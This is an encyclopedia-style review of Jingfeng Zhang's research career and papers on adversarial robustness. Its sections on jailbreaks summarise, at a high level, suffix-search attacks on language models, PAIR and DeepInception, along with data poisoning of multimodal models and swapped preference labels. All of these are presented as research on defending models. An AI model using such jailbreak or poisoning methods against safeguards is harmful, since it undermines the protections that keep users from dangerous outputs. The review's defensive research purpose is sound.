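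The attacker in this study tries to make the test miss a real difference between two sets. They alter one set within a perturbation bound, using a form of PGD that lowers the test's own measure of difference. A combined version of the attack works against six kinds of test at once. Xu and colleagues proved that the guaranteed minimum detection rate falls as the bound grows. The experiments are the main evidence that the attack works, because a weaker guarantee does not mean that detection must fail.

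Their defence resembles adversarial training. At each step it alters a set to make the test miss the difference, then adjusts the kernel to detect the difference anyway. The table gives detection rates for the earlier deep-kernel test and the version with a robust kernel, where a rate of 1 means the test always detects the difference.

| Data | Deep kernel, no attack | Deep kernel, attacked | Robust kernel, no attack | Robust kernel, attacked |
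|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blob (synthetic) | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| HDGM (synthetic) | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Higgs (particle physics) | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The attack is effective on all five datasets. Running all six tests and counting a warning from any one of them as a detection helps only partly, since the detection rate on CIFAR-10 still falls from 1.00 to 0.43. The defence works very well on the two image datasets but poorly on the other three, which matters because scientific data are an important use of these tests. Xu and colleagues suspected that the poor results came from the cross-over mixture that had motivated FAT, along with too little training data, and proposed a gentler, FAT-style search as a remedy.

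SAMMD was not among the six tests, so the study does not show that it fails. But the attack defeated the most similar test, the deep-kernel test, when the attacker knew the kernel's settings. The study tested the defence only against PGD-family attacks, the kind used to train it, and GAIRAT's results under PGD had proved misleading.

### Robust features without labels

Zhang and Xu next studied models that learn from unlabelled images and later adapt to a labelled task. Contrastive learning makes two randomly transformed views of each image, for example by cropping or recolouring it. It then trains a network to give the two views similar internal representations and different images dissimilar ones. Adversarial contrastive learning (ACL) also perturbs the views to make them as hard as possible to match. Finding these perturbations is so slow that running ACL on ImageNet-1K, which has over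 a million images, would take about 650 hours on four graphics processors.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection*, reduced the training time by using a chosen subset of the data. They measured robustness without labels, as the distance between a network's representation of an image and its representation of the worst altered version. They sought the subset that would most reduce this distance on a small validation set.

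Trying every subset is impossible, so the method, RCS, builds the subset one batch at a time. It computes how training on each batch would change the network, adds the batch whose change would most reduce the distance, updates the network and repeats. Xu and colleagues proved a limit on how far this greedy choice can fall short of the best subset, but this limit grows with the subset's size, so the guarantee is loose.

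On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, RCS made training about four times faster with little loss of robustness. The next table gives results for networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K, with images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, and adapted to CIFAR-10. "Frozen" means only a final classifier learned from the labelled images, and "Retrained" means the whole network then went through adversarial training.

| Pretraining | Hours | Frozen: standard (%) | Frozen: AutoAttack (%) | Retrained: standard (%) | Retrained: AutoAttack (%) |
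|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive | 147.4 | 84.36 | 0.01 | 86.63 | 49.71 |
| ACL, random subset | 94.3 | 68.75 | 15.89 | 84.75 | 50.12 |
| ACL, RCS subset | 111.8 | 70.02 | 22.45 | 85.23 | 52.21 |

When the network is frozen, selecting the subset with RCS gives 6.6 points more robust accuracy than choosing it at random. Pretraining matters much less once the network is retrained. Ordinary contrastive learning then comes within 2.5 points of RCS in robust accuracy and has higher standard accuracy. Nobody ran ACL on the full collection, so it is unknown how much accuracy is lost by using a subset at this scale.

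In *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization* (2023), Xu, Zhang and colleagues tried to improve the representations rather than the speed. They treated an image as a combination of content, which determines its label, and style, which random transformations can change. Their method, AIR, penalises the network if the relation between an image and its adversarial version depends on which transformation was applied beforehand. A second penalty does the same for images without adversarial changes.

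AIR improved on DynACL, the strongest earlier method, raising standard accuracy on the STL-10 image dataset from 69.59% to 72.30% and robust accuracy from 46.49% to 47.66%. It also raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with common defects such as blur from 65.60% to 66.75%. The gains are modest, but each is several times larger than the reported variation between runs.

### Learning from an unreliable teacher

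The work with Zhu used soft labels, which are the probabilities that a trained "teacher" network assigns to each class. In distillation, a "student" network learns to imitate these probabilities. Adversarial distillation applies this to adversarial examples, with a teacher that has already had adversarial training.

In *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021) noticed that the student in adversarial distillation trains on adversarial examples made against itself, which the teacher has never seen. As the student becomes more robust, these examples get harder and the teacher misclassifies more of them.

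Their method, introspective adversarial distillation (IAD), is meant to vary the student's trust from image to image:

- If the teacher classifies both the original and the altered image correctly, the student follows the teacher.
- If the teacher is right only on the original, the student also tries to match its own prediction for the unaltered image.
- If the teacher is wrong on both, the student relies on itself.

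In practice, a single formula replaces the three cases. If p is the probability the teacher gives the correct class on the altered image, the teacher's weight is α = p^β and the weight on the student's own prediction is 1 − α. The main experiments set β to 0.1, so the teacher's weight falls much less sharply than under the three-case rule. A teacher that gives the correct class a probability of only 1% still has a weight of 0.63. In IAD-I, one of two versions, the teacher's part keeps its full weight and only the student's part varies. Both versions begin with a period in which the student relies entirely on the teacher.

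These results are for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, with a teacher of the same design. IAD-I and IAD-II build on two earlier distillation methods, ARD and AKD².

| Model | Standard accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (standard adversarial training) | 83.06 | 50.21 | 46.70 |
| ARD | 83.13 | 51.36 | 48.05 |
| AKD² | 83.52 | 51.36 | 48.08 |
| IAD-I | 82.09 | 52.14 | 48.66 |
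| IAD-II | 83.21 | 51.85 | 48.58 |

These gains persist under AutoAttack, unlike GAIRAT's. But most of the improvement over the teacher comes from distillation itself, and IAD adds only about half a point. IAD-I also loses a point of standard accuracy. With a teacher trained by TRADES, IAD-I again did best under AutoAttack, at 50.17%, but IAD-II fell slightly below its teacher (48.91% against 49.47%).

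Zhu is the first author and Han is the corresponding author. Zhang is fourth of nine authors, with no special mark, and Niu is sixth. The order fits a project led by Han's group, but it leaves Zhang's contribution unclear.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) later gave a different explanation for why robust teachers can harm students. Some training images are too hard for a small student to learn robustly. If the teacher is very confident about these images, the student fits misleading patterns that an attacker can exploit, while an uncertain teacher helps prevent this. IAD relies more on a teacher when the teacher gives the correct class a high probability, so on such images it could favour the guidance that the 2026 paper found harmful.

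## Auckland and later affiliations, 2023–2026

Zhang moved to the University of Auckland's School of Computer Science in mid-2023. According to his homepage, he began advising two Auckland students in July 2023, just after his JST project ended and he finished advising two master's students at Shandong University. A preprint from that October lists Auckland as his first affiliation and RIKEN AIP as his second. July is therefore the most likely starting month, though he may have begun advising slightly before or after taking up the post.

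### The lectureship

Zhang equates his lectureship with a tenured assistant professorship. The university awarded him a New Staff Research Grant for the 2024 and 2025 financial years. He kept his link with Japan as a visiting scientist at RIKEN AIP, and in April 2024 he lectured online at the University of Tokyo for the third year running.

Zhang supervises Zihao Luo, a master's student, and co-supervises Xin Chen, a doctoral student, with Gillian Dobbie, a professor in the school. He also advises Di Zhao, a doctoral student of Dobbie and Yun Sing Koh. ML Anthology lists Luo as first author of a 2025 paper with Zhang on preventing attackers from discovering which images were used to fine-tune an image generator. Zhao is first author of two papers with Zhang, from 2025 and 2026, on models that must handle kinds of data absent from their training.

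Some of his Auckland work is on recognising individual animals. He belongs to ReID-Wild, a project to recognise individual stoats in camera-trap photographs so that conservationists can control them better. The project began in 2025, according to its *About* page. The University of Auckland's *CARE Toolkit* page lists him as one of six supervisors of its wildlife work, which includes recognising individual kiwi.

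### Auckland, KAUST and NYU Abu Dhabi

The University of Auckland is probably still Zhang's main employer. The homepage is weak evidence because its latest news is from May 2024, but the university's *Staff* page for ReID-Wild, which must date from 2025 or later, lists him as a tenured lecturer. It also lists him as an associate editor of two journals and an area chair, who oversees paper reviews, for leading conferences. A NeurIPS 2025 paper also gives Auckland as his first affiliation.

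That paper lists a second affiliation for Zhang, King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, but doesn't state his role there. He has written ten papers with Di Wang of KAUST since 2024, so he seems more likely to hold a visiting or joint post alongside Auckland than to have moved.

Zhang's time at NYU Abu Dhabi is harder to date. His profile there lists him as a research associate with the same doctorate, but it is undated and doesn't mention Auckland or RIKEN. He also lists a talk there in February 2024. *MP-Nav* (Zhang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2025) improved data-poisoning attacks on models that combine images and text by choosing more carefully which concepts to confuse and which training examples to alter. Its subject matches the "robust multimodal models" on the NYU Abu Dhabi profile, and none of his four co-authors on it appears on any other paper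 under his name in ML Anthology.

The connection therefore probably dates from around 2024 or 2025. It could have been a visit, a secondary post or a period away from Auckland, and the order is unclear from the available evidence.

### A namesake at Alibaba

ML Anthology credits Jingfeng Zhang with 42 publications, but some belong to another person. *ACE* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that creates and edits images from written instructions, and *VACE* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar one for video. Both papers list a Jingfeng Zhang among their authors and place all of them at Tongyi Lab, part of the Chinese company Alibaba. The Auckland researcher gave Auckland as his address in the same period.

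Two more papers in the index, *SCEdit* and *ICE-Bench*, are almost certainly by the Alibaba researcher too. All five names on *SCEdit* and six of the seven on *ICE-Bench* also appear on *ACE*. Shared co-authors are still weaker evidence than a stated affiliation, since the name Jingren Zhou appears both on *ACE* and on the distillation paper that Zhang wrote with Jianing Zhu.

Removing these four leaves 38 entries. At least one of those, a 2025 paper on changing the emotional effect of images, shares no co-author with the rest, and its attribution remains uncertain. The earlier counts of joint papers with Han, Niu, Xu and Zhu don't change, because none of these co-authors appears on the doubtful papers.

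### Robust fine-tuning

At Auckland, Zhang turned mainly to the robustness of foundation models, as he had planned. Fine-tuning adapts such a model to a particular task, and robust fine-tuning uses adversarial examples so that the adapted model also resists attacks.

In *AutoLoRa*, Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023) traced a weakness of existing methods to training the same weights for both standard and robust accuracy. They found that the gradients for the two goals pointed in very different directions, so an update that helps one goal can hurt the other.

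Their remedy uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which represents a change to a large matrix of weights as the product of two much smaller matrices. This adds a side branch with less than 5% as many weights as the main network. Unaltered images train the branch and adversarial examples train the main network, through this loss:

λ₁ · CE(branch(x), y) + (1 − λ₁) · CE(main(x′), y) + λ₂ · KL(main(x′), branch(x))

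CE is the ordinary classification loss, and KL measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ. The last term trains the main network's prediction for the altered image x′ to match the branch's prediction for the original x. The branch acts as a teacher, as in the distillation work with Zhu, and users discard it after training.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are set automatically. If s is the share of training images that the branch classifies correctly, then λ₁ = 1 − s and λ₂ = 6s. As s rises, training shifts from unaltered images towards adversarial ones. The learning rate also halves automatically when robust accuracy stops improving. TWINS, the best earlier method, needed a separate search for good settings on each dataset.

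These results are for a 50-layer ResNet that had already had adversarial training on ImageNet-1K:

| Dataset | TWINS: standard (%) | AutoLoRa: standard (%) | TWINS: AutoAttack (%) | AutoLoRa: AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.50 | 86.93 | 51.73 | 52.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.52 | 66.20 | 28.37 | 29.50 |
| Textures | 54.22 | 53.35 | 23.88 | 25.59 |
| Dog breeds | 63.64 | 62.33 | 14.41 | 17.44 |
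| Bird species | 63.58 | 62.78 | 23.71 | 24.40 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 69.41 | 69.85 | 42.27 | 42.63 |

AutoLoRa is more accurate than the other methods under AutoAttack on all six datasets, both with this network and with a smaller 18-layer one. The gains are mostly around one percentage point, and standard accuracy falls on three datasets with the larger network and on all six with the smaller one. Xu and colleagues also chose which training checkpoint to report by its accuracy on the test images, which probably raises every method's scores a little.

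The method depends heavily on how the model was pretrained. On the textures dataset, an 18-layer network reached 27.34% accuracy under the PGD-10 attack after adversarial pretraining, but only 9.63% after ordinary pretraining. Reaching the higher figure therefore requires a model that has already been adversarially trained. These ResNets are also much smaller and narrower than the term "foundation model" usually suggests. Zhang's next papers tested language models.

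### Correcting noisy preferences

Developers align a language model (make its answers helpful and harmless) partly by training it on human preferences. Each example has a prompt and two responses, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Careless or biased annotators, or an attacker, can swap the two marks. *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, by Kong, Xu and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024), proposed a way to find and reverse such swaps. Zhang, the corresponding author, had studied a similar problem with wrong labels at RIKEN AIP, but this paper aimed to correct the errors.

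The method, PerpCorrect, relies on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a model finds a text. For each pair it calculates

PPLDiff = log PPL(prompt + preferred response) − log PPL(prompt + rejected response)

A well-aligned model should assign a higher probability to the better response. If the "preferred" response has a perplexity of 12 and the "rejected" one 8, PPLDiff is log(12/8), or about 0.41, and the positive value suggests that the labels were swapped.

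An unaligned model can't make this distinction, so PerpCorrect first trains a helper model on about 50 pairs known to be correct. The PPLDiff values then form two overlapping bell curves, one for correct pairs and one for swapped pairs. PerpCorrect takes the clearest cases from both ends, reverses the apparent swaps, and adds them all to the helper's training data. It repeats this process until the curves separate, then reverses every pair on the swapped side of the point where they cross.

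Kong and colleagues randomly swapped the preferred and rejected responses in between 10% and 40% of the pairs in a dialogue dataset, then trained Llama2-7B, an open language model, on the result. DPO is a common method that trains directly on preference pairs, and rDPO adjusts DPO for an estimated share of swapped pairs. The table shows reward accuracy, a win rate measured on separate test preferences.

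| Share of pairs swapped | DPO (%) | rDPO (%) | PerpCorrect with DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.53 | 96.65 | 97.51 |
| 20% | 82.62 | 95.22 | 96.24 |
| 30% | 68.50 | 93.90 | 95.53 |
| 40% | 53.15 | 90.45 | 94.92 |

rDPO achieves most of PerpCorrect's improvement over DPO, at least on this dataset. On a harder dataset, with the smaller model phi-2 and 40% of pairs swapped, rDPO fell to 45.20% while PerpCorrect reached 68.49%.

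PerpCorrect's results depend heavily on the number of correct pairs. In a test with 40% swaps, accuracy was 95.43% with 50 correct pairs but 81.40% with ten, below rDPO's result. PerpCorrect is also slow because it repeatedly trains a helper model as large as the final one.

Random swaps are probably easier to correct than real mistakes. Annotators are likely to disagree most about pairs of similar quality, where PPLDiff is close to zero. A shared bias could also affect the 50 trusted pairs.

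### Short training against long jailbreaks

The paper closest to Zhang's earlier work applies adversarial training to jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a language model give harmful answers it would normally refuse. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that add a suffix to a harmful request. The attacker searches for the string of tokens (words or pieces of words) that makes the model most likely to begin a compliant answer. Adversarial training then teaches the model to refuse the request even with the suffix attached, and also includes ordinary instructions so that the model stays useful.

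Suffix length plays a role similar to the perturbation bound for images. A longer suffix gives the attacker more freedom, but finding one takes more memory and time. Fu and colleagues concluded that training on suffixes whose length is proportional to √M is enough to defend against suffixes of length M.

The important quantity is the ratio √M_test / M_train, where M_test is the suffix length used in the attack and M_train the suffix length used in training. The ratio is about 0.55 for training at length 10 and an attack at length 30, and it is the same for training at length 20 and an attack at length 120. An attack four times as long therefore requires training suffixes only twice as long. The rule leaves the constant of proportionality open, so it does not imply that training at length 11, roughly the square root of 120, is enough to stop a 120-token attack.

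### The proof for a linear transformer

Fu and colleagues proved their result for a much simpler system than a language model. They used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with only one attention layer and without the usual non-linear step. Its input is a list of N solved examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), in which each yᵢ is a fixed linear function of xᵢ, followed by a new x whose y it must predict. The attacker appends M more examples and may move each of their x values by at most ε.

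The worst attack is too difficult to calculate exactly. Fu and colleagues replaced the training loss with a formula that is never smaller, then worked out the weights the model reaches if it trains on that formula indefinitely. For these weights they proved

error under attack ≤ O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴)

where d is the number of features in each x and O(·) leaves out constant factors. The last term contains the ratio √M_test / M_train raised to the fourth power. The square root arises because the strength of an attack grows roughly with the square of its length: the test attack enters the bound once, while the training attack enters through an inverse that is squared. Doubling the attack length multiplies the last term by 4, and doubling the training length divides it by 16.

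This gives a reason to expect training on short attacks to help against longer ones, but it is limited support for the claim about language models. The result is an upper bound, so the actual error need not follow the same pattern. The full version of the bound is also large, never below 2Tr(Λ), where Tr(Λ) is the total variance of the features. That is four times the error of a model that ignores its input and always answers zero, which no attacker could increase. The proof therefore shows how a guarantee changes with attack length, but not that the trained model is robust.

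The analogy with jailbreaks is also loose. Fu and colleagues pointed out that replacing one token with another changes the input by a limited amount, like moving x by at most ε. But the attacker in the proof only wants a wrong number, while someone attempting a jailbreak wants a particular harmful answer. Evidence that the rule works in practice has to come from the experiments.

### Tests on five language models

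Fu and colleagues trained each of five models (Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) at six suffix lengths from 5 to 50 tokens, using an attack called GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). They then attacked each model on 100 harmful requests, using suffixes at eight lengths from 5 to 120 tokens. Another language model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

Training at length 20 reduced attack success by at least 30% in every experiment, including attacks with 120 tokens. When GCG was also the test attack, the correlation between attack success and √M_test / M_train was above 0.7 for all five models. Training Vicuna took 13.8 hours at length 20, about a third less than the 20.4 hours at length 50.

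Results for attacks not used in training were mixed. For the GCQ attack, the correlation was about 0.7 on Mistral, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 but zero on Llama-3. Two other attacks showed no clear correlation on most models. Fu and colleagues attributed this to the training, which had reduced the success of those attacks almost to zero. That is good for the defence but leaves little variation for testing the rule.

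Even the strong correlations don't show that attack success depends on the square root of M_test. If longer attack suffixes are stronger and training on longer suffixes helps, attack success will also tend to rise with M_test / M_train. Comparing how well different powers of M_test fit the results would be a sharper test. The experiments therefore give more support to the practical advice, that training on short suffixes can protect against much longer ones, than to the exact formula.

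Protection also varied for attacks without a suffix. Training with suffixes of length 20 cut DeepInception's success rate against Vicuna from 76% to zero. The success rate of PAIR, which uses a language model to write its prompts, fell from 84% to 42%, but it was 55% after training at length 50, so longer training suffixes evidently do little against this attack. The training also made the models less useful in general, though their answers remained roughly as good as those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

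Zhang is third of the four authors. Shaopeng Fu, the first author, and Di Wang, the last and corresponding author, are both at KAUST. The order suggests that Wang's group led the project, and the paper does not specify what Zhang contributed.

### Stated aims and public views

On his homepage, Zhang gives his long-term goal as "safe, trustworthy, reliable, and extensible" machine learning. He lists his more immediate interests as the theory of trustworthy machine learning, robust foundation models and ways to adapt them reliably. The later Auckland page has a similar list, with "scalable" in place of "reliable, and extensible".

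His homepage, list of talks and university profiles contain no statement on AI regulation or large-scale risks from advanced AI, though he may have expressed views on these subjects elsewhere. His talks up to April 2024 all have technical titles, and four between October 2023 and February 2024 presented his work on adversarial contrastive learning. The PerpCorrect paper, which he co-wrote, discusses alignment as a technical problem of training models on human preferences.
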